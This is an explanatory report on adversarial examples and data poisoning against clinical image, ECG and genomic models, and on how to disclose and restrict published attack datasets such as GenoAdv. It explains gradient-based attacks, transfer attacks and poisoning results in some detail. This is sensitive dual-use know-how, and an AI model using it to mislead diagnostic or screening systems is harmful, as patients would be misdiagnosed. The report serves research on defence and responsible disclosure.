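# Publishing adversarial attack datasets for clinical and genomic AI models: misuse risk, disclosure and usage restrictions

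## Adversarial examples in clinical and genomic models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) that the idea predates deep learning, since spammers were already misspelling words to get past filters. Researchers have since made such inputs for models that read medical scans, heart traces and DNA, and they often publish the inputs along with the code that makes them. Publication lets other groups check the finding and repair their models, but it also gives the same files to anyone who wants to mislead a diagnostic or screening system. The seriousness of this risk depends a good deal on technical matters, especially what an attacker needs to know about the model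 and whether the altered input still represents the same case.

### What the models do

A clinical model reads patient data, such as scans, heart traces or records, to support diagnosis or treatment. Finlayson and colleagues built three representative models to detect diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) in photographs of the back of the eye, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. All three started from the same off-the-shelf network, already trained to classify everyday photographs, which the researchers trained further on public medical images. Diagnostic models were already moving beyond research at the time. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration announced its approval of the first computer-vision algorithm allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician's input.

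Electrocardiogram classifiers are another common case. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, work with models that sort recordings into normal and abnormal rhythms. Implanted recorders can run for years and produce more data than clinicians can read, so a model that flags suspicious stretches is clearly useful.

A genomic foundation model is pre-trained on large amounts of DNA or RNA sequence and then adapted to particular tasks, many of which are classification. *GenoArmory* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on these models, uses 26 datasets of sequences between 70 and 1,000 letters long. The tasks include predicting whether a sequence is a promoter (a stretch of DNA that helps switch a nearby gene on), whether a regulatory protein binds there, and whether the proteins around which the DNA winds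 carry a certain chemical mark.

Variant effect prediction, which assesses whether a particular mutation causes disease, is closer to the clinic. In *SafeGenes*, Zhan and Moore (2025) study models adapted to this task for inherited heart conditions. They note that most current genomic models lack disease-specific adaptation, which limits their direct use in clinical decisions. For now, the clinical stakes are therefore more immediate for the image and heart-trace models than for the genomic ones. Promoter detection can still matter indirectly. Krishnan and Rangarajan, who described their attack on a promoter classifier in an Effective Altruism Forum post, note that later steps of an analysis inherit the classifier's mistakes, for instance when a laboratory interprets a patient's variants or a company screens orders for synthetic DNA.

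### The definition, and how an attack on an image works

Luo and colleagues give the definition in a form that serves for images as well as for DNA. Take a model f, an input X and its correct label y. An adversarial example is an altered input X′ for which

f(X′) ≠ y, subject to d(X, X′) ≤ ε.

Here d measures the distance between the original and the altered input, and ε (epsilon) is the budget, the largest distance allowed. For images, d is usually the largest change to any single pixel. For DNA, a natural choice is the number of letters changed.

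The formula uses y, the label of the original X, for X′ as well, without checking that y is still correct after the change. The distance limit takes the place of that check, on the assumption that a small enough change cannot alter the correct label.

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies adversarial examples as "evasion" attacks, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model without changing the model itself. In a poisoning attack, by contrast, the attacker tampers with the training data.

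How does one find X′? With access to the inside of an image classifier it is surprisingly easy. During training, a quantity called the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the gradient of the loss shows how to adjust the model's parameters so as to reduce it. An attacker takes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead, and goes uphill. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed doing this in one step:

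x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

L is the loss, θ is the model's parameters, and ∇ₓ L holds one number per pixel, which is positive if brightening that pixel would make the model more wrong. The formula keeps only the sign of each number and brightens or darkens the pixel by exactly ε to match. In the best-known demonstration, on a large photograph classifier, ε was about the smallest brightness step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

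Why should such a tiny change matter? A linear model makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and the model's score is the sum of each pixel's value times a weight. Let the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, be 0.01. Now raise every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each pixel adds 0.0001 to the score on average, which is nothing, but there are 10,000 of them and they all push the same way, so the score moves by

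0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0.

If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic curve, a shift from −0.5 to +0.5 raises the probability of disease from about 38% to about 62%, and the diagnosis flips. If the pixel changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift would then be about 0.01, a hundred times smaller, which is why ordinary camera noise does not have this effect. The limit on each pixel stays fixed while the total shift grows with the number of pixels, so larger images are easier to attack, other things being equal. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a simple linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, with changes that were visible but left the digits readable to a person.

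They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they are "too linear". That argument has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests it by tracing how a network behaves along the line from an original image to its adversarial version. If the linear explanation were right, both images should sit in one region where the network acts as a linear function. They sat in different regions, and the network was noticeably less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Wiedeman and Wang favour another explanation, in which models pick up statistical patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to a person and are easy to disturb. The attack works whichever explanation is right, but the linear example, though exact for linear models, is probably best treated as an aid to intuition for deep networks.

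A stronger version repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y))).

In projected gradient descent, the attacker takes a small step of size α, applies Π to return any pixel that exceeds the budget to its limit, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. The attacker is increasing the loss, so the "descent" is on the negative of the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points for a handful of test images, and the final losses clustered closely. They conjectured from this, without proving it, that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better. Finlayson and colleagues used this attack on their eye, lung and skin classifiers, and it succeeded against all of them.

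### Why DNA is different

Attacks on image models do not carry over directly to DNA. An image is a grid of numbers that an attacker can change by any amount, but each position in a DNA sequence holds one of four letters, A, C, G or T. The smallest possible change replaces a whole letter, so an attacker has to search among substitutions instead of following a gradient. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) make the same point about discrete inputs in general, including text.

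Krishnan and Rangarajan report that changing two or three letters in a 300-letter sequence was often enough to mislead their classifier. There are 44,850 ways to choose two positions in a sequence of that length, and each chosen position can take any of three other letters, which gives 44,850 × 9 = 403,650 variants with exactly two substitutions. A computer could test all of them on a model. With exactly three substitutions there are more than 120 million variants, and an attacker would want some way of searching them.

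Anyone who has the original DNA sequence can compare it with the altered one and see exactly which letters differ, but without the original the changes are invisible. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), which concerns corrupted training data rather than altered inputs, observes that DNA lacks the "semantic transparency" of ordinary language. A person can recognize a garbled sentence and throw it out, but a stretch of DNA with three wrong letters still looks like ordinary DNA.

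The small alphabet may also help defenders. Krishnan and Rangarajan suggest that a model hardened against one family of attacks might resist others, because plausible edits must follow the same biological regularities. They call this a working hypothesis and have not yet tested it.

Before a sequence model processes a sequence, it converts the letters into lists of numbers called embeddings. An attacker with access to the model's internals can use gradients to perturb these embeddings. Zhan and Moore did this with models that predict the effects of mutations. On their cardiomyopathy data, the model's ability to separate harmful from harmless variants fell from 0.80 to 0.62 in one analysis and from 0.78 to 0.73 in another, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A perturbed embedding helps developers see how fragile the model is, but it need not correspond to any actual sequence,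 so nobody could synthesize it in a lab or enter it in a submission form.

### Whether the right answer stays the same

Label invariance is the assumption that an altered input has the same true label as the original. This is easy to check for an everyday photograph, because a person can look at both versions and see the same dog.

Medical images are a little harder because the correct diagnosis is often disputed. Finlayson and colleagues point out that even specialist radiologists disagree about well-defined tasks. This makes tampering harder to catch, since a surprising answer on a borderline scan does not look suspicious. It does not really threaten label invariance, because a change too faint to see leaves the correct diagnosis the same. Electrocardiograms are more difficult. Wiedeman and Wang, citing earlier work, note that the standard iterated attack leaves square-wave artefacts that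 no heart would produce. A cardiologist might well notice them, although later attacks avoid them.

The assumption that a small change to the input leaves the correct answer unchanged is doubtful for DNA. Changing a single letter can turn a working gene into one that causes disease, and no one can tell by looking at the sequence whether it has. The problem is most acute in variant effect prediction, where the task is to distinguish sequences that differ by one mutation. Changing another letter to attack the model may also change the correct answer.

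Kuleshov and colleagues avoided this problem for one kind of sequence. Cells read the protein-coding parts of a gene in groups of three letters, called codons. Several codons often encode the same building block of a protein, and swapping one of these for another leaves the protein unchanged. The researchers set the distance between two sequences to zero if such swaps turn one into the other and to infinity otherwise, and allowed only changes of distance zero. The models had to distinguish real coding stretches of mouse DNA from versions with half the letters scrambled. A real stretch keeps its correct label after these swaps because it still encodes the same protein. The swaps cut one neural network's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9% and another's from 90.8% to 8.0%. This is probably the cleanest evidence that models of DNA have adversarial examples in the full sense of the definition, though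 the models were small, trained by the researchers themselves, and older than today's genomic foundation models.

The rule does not help with promoters, which do not encode protein. Krishnan and Rangarajan instead required their altered sequences to keep certain statistical features of natural DNA. They acknowledge that these features are proxies and that the claim that the label still holds is "an assumption, not a proof of functional invariance." They suggest laboratory experiments as a future check. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness in Classification tasks using DNA Language Models*, Yoo, Shin and colleagues (2024) ran attacks that preserved biological meaning to different degrees. The attack that reduced accuracy the most was also the most likely to have changed the sequence's biological meaning. They too relied on computed proxies, such as whether a standard search tool still matched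 the altered sequence to known ones, and they say that biological experiments are still needed.

If an edit disables a promoter and the model stops classifying the sequence as a promoter, the model is right and the "successful attack" is a labeling error. Later training on that example with its old label teaches the model something false. It is unclear from these studies how often this happens in published genomic attack data.

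### What the attacker knows

NIST defines a white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and says the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can only query the model and may see nothing but its answers. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they use only the interface that ordinary users have. An attacker might also have partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters, or data similar to the training data. Both cases are easy to imagine in medical imaging. Finlayson and colleagues trained all their classifiers on public data, and they observe that nearly all the most successful published systems of the time started from the same small set of networks.

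An adversarial example made against one model can also fool another, which is called transfer. Someone who cannot see inside a hospital's model can therefore build or download a similar one, run a white-box attack on it, and hope the result also fools the hospital's model. Wiedeman and Wang explain that this often works because models trained for the same task on similar data tend to learn the same fragile patterns, even when their parameters are quite different.

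Adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, but not always, and they can lose much of their effect. Kuleshov and colleagues measured transfer between neural networks that classified restaurant and shop reviews as positive or negative. Examples made against one network cut its accuracy from 94.7% to 33.2%. The same examples lowered a second network's accuracy only from 94.2% to 85.2%, and a third's from 94.9% to 91.0%. They did not report the equivalent test for DNA. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar gap with images. Their hardened network for small colour photographs got 46% right under white-box attack and 64% under transferred attacks. How well attacks transfer between genomic models remains an open question. Krishnan and Rangarajan write that black-box attacks often transfer across architectures, but list testing this on genomic models as future work. Luo and colleagues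 call the effectiveness of transferred examples for training "questionable", which is part of why they generated theirs with several methods on several models.

### Adversarial training and the attack success rate

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels so that it resists them. Mądry and colleagues set it out as a contest in two layers:

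min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part is the attack, which finds the permitted change δ to each training input x that makes the model most wrong. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters θ so that the model gets even that worst case right. In practice the two alternate, and each round attacks the current model, so the examples keep changing as the model improves. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as continually updating the supply of adversarial examples. A downloaded file of examples stays fixed, because it was made against a particular model at a particular time. Wiedeman and Wang call adversarial training the best known defence, but say it is computationally demanding and tends to lower accuracy on unaltered data.

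Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of a model's accuracy, or of its correct predictions, that the attack destroys. Studies define this rate differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Luo and colleagues use the relative drop in accuracy. By that measure, the fall from 94.6% to 8.9% in the mouse-gene experiment would be a success rate of about 91%. Krishnan and Rangarajan count an attack on a sequence as successful if the model's confidence falls far enough, even if its answer does not change, and they report rates between 20% and 50% on that basis.

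On a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of each answer, a model that starts at 90% accuracy does no better than guessing after a 44% relative drop, which takes it to 50%. A larger drop means the attack is pushing the model towards wrong answers, rather than just making its answers random.

### What a release may contain

"Attack material" covers three kinds of thing, and they are useful in different ways.

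- Adversarial examples are the altered inputs themselves, ideally with their originals and labels. A developer can run them through a model to see how it copes, or add them to its training data. Someone with worse intentions can submit them as they are, with very little skill, but is limited to the inputs in the file and to models on which those inputs happen to work.
- Attack code produces new examples. It frees the recipient from the inputs that the researchers picked and, just as important, from the model they picked. A developer needs this for adversarial training in the full sense, with fresh examples at every round. An attacker can point it at a target, provided the target's internals are available or the system accepts enough queries.
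- Trained models are the exact versions that the researchers attacked. With them other scientists can reproduce the results and try out defences on equal terms. They also give every recipient white-box access to those models, and so a place to rehearse in private, without sending a single query that the operator of a real system might notice. If a laboratory happens to be running the same published model, the rehearsal is the real thing.

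Some projects release one of these and some release everything. Luo and colleagues published all three, including a dataset of adversarial examples called GenoAdv.

According to their ethics statement, the released samples can make existing genomic models give wrong classifications, but training on adversarial examples is an efficient way to make those models more resistant. Nothing in the released files limits their use to this kind of training.

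## The case for publishing attacks openly

Advocates of open publication accept that people can misuse a released attack, but argue that defenders gain more from the release than attackers do. They say researchers should therefore give everyone the examples, code and trained models at the same time, without vetting recipients or restricting how they use the files.

Much of the vocabulary for this position comes from a 2019 dispute over text generators, which Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. OpenAI had held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. A team at the University of Washington then built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code and the dataset, though researchers had to email the team for the larger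 versions until it released them several months later. The team reasoned that researchers have to imitate an attacker to prepare for one. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, released his own team's model in full and wrote that "it is necessary for these tools to be accessible" if researchers are to guard against misuse. Both teams borrowed their reasoning from computer security, where people who find a flaw in software usually make it public.

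### Defenders need attacks they can run

In practice, researchers can find out how a model behaves under attack only by attacking it. They summarize the result as robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model gets right under every permitted change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out that nobody can compute it exactly for realistic networks. An attack gives only an upper limit, because it may miss changes that would have fooled the model.

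Suppose a model reads 100 scans correctly. Two attacks each fool it on 30 of them, with 10 scans in common. A developer who has only the first attack will report a robust accuracy of 70%. With both, the figure drops to 50%, because together they fool the model on 30 + 30 − 10 = 50 scans. A third attack might lower the figure further but could not raise it. If the laboratory that invented the second attack doesn't publish it, every other developer will keep an estimate that is too high.

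Genomics researchers make the same point about their own field. In *FIMBA*, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi (2024) attacked models that detect cancer or COVID-19 from gene expression, a measure of how active each gene is in a sample. They recommend that developers attack their own models in advance, record which samples are most vulnerable, and use adversarial training or add a separate attack detector. They say this is not a widely accepted practice in genomics. Krishnan and Rangarajan also describe their promoter project as a way to test a model and then strengthen it with the same test.

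Ordinary testing can miss a targeted attack even when the damage is severe. In one experiment in *Poisoning the Genome*, the researchers reversed every training label for one region of BRCA1, a gene in which harmful variants raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The classifier's score in that region fell from 0.849 to 0.415, which is worse than guessing. In another region of the gene, it fell only to 0.791. The overall score was 0.661, which the researchers think an unsuspecting evaluator might attribute to noisy data. This was an extreme case, with nearly half of all the training labels wrong. Still, a tester who knows about the attack will know to check each region separately.

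### What happened when outsiders tested the defences

The best evidence for openness comes from image classification, where designers of defences repeatedly overestimated their own work. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers that a leading machine-learning conference accepted that year. The designers claimed, without mathematical proof, that all nine could withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, and the researchers' attacks defeated six of those completely and the other partially.

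A defence can disrupt the gradient that standard attacks follow without making the model's answers more reliable. Rounding the pixel values does this because the output no longer changes smoothly with the input. Adding randomness makes the gradient different each time, and a very long chain of processing can make it vanishingly small or extremely large. In each case, standard attacks fail and the defence looks strong, but adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues found them by approximating the missing gradients and averaging over the randomness.

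The table compares the accuracy under attack that designers reported for their defences with the accuracy the outsiders measured, with the same limits on how much an attack could change the input.

| Defence | Designers' figure | Figure from Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse encoding of pixel values | 50% | 0% |
| Coarse encoding plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the image | over 60% | 0% |
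| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

The extra encoding in the second row made the model less robust than adversarial training alone, which had left Mądry and colleagues' model with 47% accuracy at the same limit. In the designers' own tests, examples transferred from a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while their direct attack cut it only to 80%. An attacker with full access ought to do at least as well as one without it, so the direct attack was probably too weak. The designers of the random resizing defence had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it as computationally "impossible", but the outsiders ran one.

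The outsiders could not push the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' defence below what its designers had claimed. Open testing also helped in this case, by giving people more reason to trust the defence.

This record is a strong argument for releasing attack code and models, and a weaker one for releasing a fixed dataset. Athalye and colleagues could test the nine defences because they had working versions of them. Four came with complete source code, and the researchers rebuilt the rest. They call releasing code and a trained model "perhaps the most useful method of making testable claims", and they published their own attacks along with the rebuilt defences. But the attacks that succeeded were adaptive, meaning the researchers designed them after studying each defence. A file of adversarial examples made earlier against another model would probably not have exposed most of these failures.

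Athalye and colleagues also listed five symptoms of obfuscated gradients and warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began using it as a pass-or-fail test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that a defence can show none of the five symptoms and still appear strong because its gradients are obfuscated. They therefore argue that designers cannot use the checklist as a substitute for a determined outside attacker.

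For RobustBench, Croce and colleagues run a standard set of four attacks on each submitted image model, independently of the people who built it. Each attack after the first runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. If an outsider finds a stronger attack, the public leaderboard shows the lower robustness score. The benchmark excludes defences that mainly hinder gradient attacks, and it offers more than 80 of the models for download, partly so that people can develop better attacks. Publishing attacks lets outsiders test defences but does not ensure that enough of them will. An earlier project, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers to submit their own evaluations, and too few did.

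*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 186 hardened models on the leaderboard. The best one for small colour photographs gets 75.28% right under attack, compared with 47% in 2018, although some of the progress comes from extra training data. Bunzel used the public records to calculate how much accuracy hardened models lose on ordinary inputs, which individual papers had rarely reported. On the most popular track, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points compared with an ordinary model of the same or similar design. A hospital would want to know this before installing a hardened model, and anyone can repeat the calculation because the leaderboard is open.

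### Whether the methods are already public

A second argument is that withholding an attack achieves little when the method is already widely known. Goodfellow and colleagues published their one-step attack formula in 2014. Croce and colleagues list seven free software libraries of attacks, most of which work on any suitable image classifier. After OpenAI withheld GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University replicated it and published their version to show that withholding it was futile.

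FIMBA gives a rough idea of how far this holds for biological data. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi used an existing library to run four older attacks on their gene-expression models. The two that needed access to the model's internals cut the neural networks' accuracy to between 0.1% and 32%, although the researchers allowed fairly large changes to the inputs. The two that needed only the model's outputs had little effect, leaving accuracy above 97% on the cancer data and between 78% and 99% on the COVID-19 data. The paper's new attack also works without the model's internals, but it did considerably more damage. The new release would therefore add little for someone who already had a copy of the model and more for someone who could only query it.

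Shevlane and Dafoe object more generally to the reasoning that one more paper makes no difference because another group will probably publish the same result soon. If every researcher reasons this way, everything gets published, including work the field would be better off withholding. They suggest asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They accept that a release matters less if attackers would discover the method themselves. They argue that the people who gain most are skilled enough to use the material but not to invent it. If the code is published too, this group includes less skilled people who could not have written the program from the paper's description.

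### Secrecy and the small laboratory

If researchers stop publishing attacks, the people with the most money and skill will be hindered least. *Poisoning the Genome* lists commercial rivals and states among those who might want to degrade somebody else's genomic model. Its experiments needed 8 high-end processors to train one model and 12 to train another. A state could easily repeat that work, but a small hospital laboratory probably could not, and without the published models it would have trouble checking whether a proposed detector works.

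This argument is stronger in medicine than in some other fields. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a defender like Facebook, which has many AI researchers, would probably make the relevant discovery anyway and so needs publication less. Many users of clinical and genomic models are hospitals and university groups with no such staff.

However, secrecy also keeps material from attackers who lack money or experience. Shevlane and Dafoe say that one should consider every potential wrongdoer, not just the most capable. The effort needed to repeat the work also matters, and it varies widely. Krishnan and Rangarajan built the first version of their promoter attack in about 48 hours at a hackathon. Withholding the code for an attack that quick to build would not delay a competent attacker for long, and publishing it would not save a competent defender much time. Secrecy affects both sides more when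 the material includes models that were expensive to train.

### What researchers have released

Recent genomic work mostly follows the open approach. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi promised to put their code, including the data preparation steps, in a public repository, and directed readers to the public sources of the data. Their generator produced 1,000 artificial samples in about 45 seconds. They warn that someone could use it to contaminate open datasets, which people can download, alter and upload again without verification. They also suggest that developers could label the same samples correctly and train more robust models on them. They set no conditions in their code statement to favour this defensive use over contamination.

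Krishnan and Rangarajan made all their code and data public and invited others, including people who work on biosecurity policy, to collaborate. They present the release as a contribution to safety and report that a few rounds of adversarial training made their classifier resist the attack.

The release that accompanied *Poisoning the Genome* in March 2026 went further and included all the code, trained models, evaluation inputs and analysis scripts. The paper's availability statement mentions no conditions of use and no advance notice to the developers of the two model families studied. Since the stated purpose is to let others reproduce the results, the published models presumably include corrupted ones. These have a defensive use, because anyone building a detector for tampered models needs known examples.

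The clinical precedent, *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019), is older. It showed that software could add signs of lung cancer to a three-dimensional CT scan or remove them. The researchers also intercepted and altered scans on a working hospital's network in an authorized security test. The paper's first page links to the source code, the datasets and a video of the hospital test. The altered scans are not strictly adversarial examples, because the tampering changes what the scan visibly shows. They fooled three expert radiologists as well as a diagnostic model.

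*Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021), which compares methods for spotting tampered scans, describes that trial. Even after the radiologists knew about the tampering, they misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added cancers and 87% of those with cancers removed. Warning them was clearly not enough, which strengthens the case for giving researchers what they need to build detectors. Advocates of openness hope for follow-up work like this comparison, although the published description of the attack may have prompted it as much as the released files did.

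Much of what someone would need to attack or defend a model that reads electrocardiograms was public before anyone published an attack. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) uses the task from the 2017 PhysioNet Challenge, an open competition to sort short recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), other rhythms and noise. Several of the successful entries were neural networks. The paper also describes a general way to make new adversarial examples from known ones, which both attackers and developers building test sets can use to expand a published dataset.

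### Why publication may help less than it does in software

Shevlane and Dafoe agree that publishing software flaws often improves security, at least once the vendor has had time to respond. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it reaches many users automatically. They criticize AI researchers for adopting this conclusion without checking whether the same conditions hold in their field.

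Publishing an attack helps defenders less when the flaw is hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Burglars and locksmiths learned the same thing, but the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, which was expensive. Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse is often more like this, because it exploits social habits. They cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People rely on voices to identify each other, and a software patch can't change that. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which might still outweigh the harm.

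Among attacks on medical models, this argument fits the tampered CT scans closely, since the attack exploits radiologists' trust in the image, and the radiologists did badly even after a warning. It fits adversarial examples less well, because the vulnerable thing is a program that somebody maintains. But Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether a flaw is superficial or built into the system's foundations, and the evidence on that question favours them. After years of public effort, the best hardened model on RobustBench still fails on about a quarter of small photographs under attack. Retraining reduces the weakness without removing it, and does nothing for old copies that other people have already downloaded.

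Supporters of open publication begin their reply with the reasons Grover's creators gave in 2019: attackers can build their own tools, secrecy is a poor form of security, and defenders need to know the attack. The last reason is much stronger for adversarial examples than for fake news. Shevlane and Dafoe themselves ask how easily people can turn knowledge of an attack into a defence, and observe that the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. With adversarial training, developers can turn attack code into a defence immediately, and they need little more than computing power and correctly labelled data.

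Publishing detectors is harder to defend on these grounds. Grover's creators found that the articles it generated were harder to detect if they had first been filtered through a detector, unless the detector was retrained on many of the articles that got past. An attacker with a copy of the detector can do the same filtering in private, which Shevlane and Dafoe count as a reason not to make detectors freely available. Detection is the main defence against tampered scans, so complete openness would let an attacker check each forgery before using it.

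## The case for publishing with advance notice and conditions of use

Researchers can warn the developers of affected models before publishing attack material, and ask anyone who downloads it to accept conditions of use. This is a middle course between unrestricted release and withholding the material, and its supporters hope to keep most of the benefits of open publication while making casual misuse harder. The fullest example in genomics is GenoArmory, a benchmark of attacks on genomic foundation models, with its dataset of adversarial examples, GenoAdv.

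### What the GenoArmory team released

Most of the components of Luo and colleagues' software were public before the team combined them. The software includes four attack methods. Projected gradient descent increases a model's loss in small repeated steps. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi designed FIMBA for gene-expression models. BERT-Attack and TextFooler come from language research and replace words in a sentence with plausible alternatives. The software also includes three defences, one of which is ordinary adversarial training, so a developer can attack a model, harden it and attack it again.

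The team ran the attacks on five models with about 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. It further trained the developers' published versions on the benchmark's tasks and released checkpoints (saved copies) of the trained models. The team measured an attack's success rate as the relative drop in accuracy. The average rate ranged from 37% for the weakest attack to 99% for the strongest.

The 26 datasets cover only three kinds of task. Ten concern chemical marks, ten concern the binding of regulatory proteins, and six concern promoters. None of them covers diagnosing disease, identifying harmful mutations or flagging dangerous orders for synthetic DNA. Someone who wanted to attack a system that does any of these would have to adapt the material to a different model.

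GenoAdv, a dataset from MAGICS Lab, the research group behind the benchmark, contains altered sequences for these tasks. According to its page on the hosting site Hugging Face, each task has its own folder, with separate files for training, tuning and testing. A developer can use the training file directly in adversarial training.

The code is also easy to obtain. According to PyPI's *recent updates for genoarmory* (2025), a feed from the public index of Python software, the team uploaded version 0.1.0 on 15 May 2025, and anyone can install it with a single command. However, the download is only 3.8 kilobytes, so most of the code is presumably in the team's separate GitHub repository. The sample commands refer to folders on what looks like the team's own computing cluster, and the team promises documentation "soon". An experienced programmer could work around these problems, but a beginner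 would probably struggle.

### The letter to the model developers

The team says it contacted the developers of the tested models before publication and shared its results and attack material with them. The paper includes an example letter to the developers of DNABERT-2 and two related models. In it, the team says that it plans to publish a benchmark, that carefully constructed sequences can make several kinds of genomic model give wrong answers, and that adversarial training remains a promising defence.

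The letter then lists what the team is providing:

- a summary of the main findings and the models' weaknesses;
- the adversarial examples and the scripts for evaluating them;
- a description of the team's ethical considerations and planned safeguards.

The team asks for comments on the risks and ways to reduce them, invites the developers to collaborate, and offers a meeting. It is not quite clear how much the developers received at this stage, because the team says it is providing the examples but ends by asking whether the developers would like "early access to the materials".

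The GenoArmory letter contains no publication date, response period or request for a particular fix. In coordinated disclosure, researchers and developers usually agree on a publication date so that developers know how long they have to prepare. The letter is closer to a courtesy notice. This helps the researchers because a developer who never replies can't delay publication, but it gives developers who want to prepare no assurance of having enough time.

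The letter that readers can see is also a slightly awkward example of advance notice. Ecosyste.ms' *DNABERT-2*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source software, lists the code for DNABERT-2 under the MAGICS-LAB account on GitHub, which also hosts GenoArmory. The letter was therefore meant for close colleagues, some of whom may already have known about the project. A letter to an outside developer, such as the company InstaDeep, which hosts the Nucleotide Transformer models, would have been a better example.

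### The conditions on the dataset

The paper's ethics statement reports the letters but sets no conditions on use. Those are on the dataset's page.

Anyone can read the description of GenoAdv, but to get the files, they must log in, agree to share their contact information and accept the lab's conditions. The notice doesn't mention any review of individual requests, so anyone who completes these steps appears to get access.

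MAGICS Lab warns visitors that misuse could include evading genomic screening or diagnostic systems, manipulating a clinical model's output to mislead healthcare decisions, and interfering with screening for biological threats. To reduce these risks, the lab allows only academic or other non-commercial research and prohibits any use in "clinical, diagnostic, or safety-critical applications". Users also agree not to try to exploit weaknesses in deployed systems. People who need broader access, for instance to carry out an authorized test of a model's robustness, can write to the lab to apply for it under special conditions.

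The ban on clinical use also covers some well-intentioned uses. A hospital that wanted to harden its diagnostic model with GenoAdv would need special permission, and so would a company that sells a genetic test. The ban may have a good medical reason, since some of the altered sequences may carry the wrong label, and a clinic should be wary of a model trained on them. But the lab doesn't give this reason or explain who qualifies for permission and how it decides.

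The terms are looser about redistribution, which the lab condemns "for harmful purposes" but does not clearly forbid for harmless ones. A student could apparently accept the conditions, download the files and put a copy on a shared drive. Others in the department would then have the files without having logged in or read the terms.

The dataset's page carries much stronger warnings than the paper does. The paper's broader impact statement says that the work "does not have immediate social implications" and that the released examples can cause misclassification, but it does not connect this to healthcare or biosecurity. The two can be reconciled if the emphasis is on "immediate", because none of the benchmark's tasks is itself a clinical decision. But a hospital scientist who read only that statement would not learn that the team had considered that clinical results could be manipulated. The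 paper probably understates the risk, while the dataset's page makes these particular files sound closer to clinical use than they are.

There is a larger mismatch between the terms for the dataset and those for the code. Luo and colleagues distribute the software package under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code if they keep the copyright notice. The package's page does not restrict use to research or ban clinical use. A company barred from using GenoAdv, or an attacker, can therefore install the package and make new adversarial examples without logging in or giving a name.

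The code lets someone attack new targets, so if the team wanted to restrict the more dangerous part of the release, it should have put the stricter conditions on the code rather than the examples. Stricter terms for the examples might still discourage the least capable people, who could use ready-made examples but lack the skill or computing power to make their own with the code. The team may have chosen a common software licence without considering how the two sets of terms would fit together.

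### Why attach conditions at all

GenoArmory does not argue for its safeguards at length. On the dataset's page, MAGICS Lab says that openly studying these weaknesses is essential to making genomic AI safer, and that it offers the dataset for "proactive defense". That explains why the lab published the dataset but not why it added conditions. The reasons for adding them are fairly easy to infer, and the best is that the risk is moderate.

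To harm a patient with GenoAdv, someone would need to find a clinical system built on one of these models or a similar one and have a way to submit an altered sequence to it. The alteration would also have to work on that system. Each step is possible, but the need for all three makes harm from this dataset fairly unlikely. Vetting every user would be a heavy response to a risk of this size, while a login and a page of conditions take an honest researcher a few minutes.

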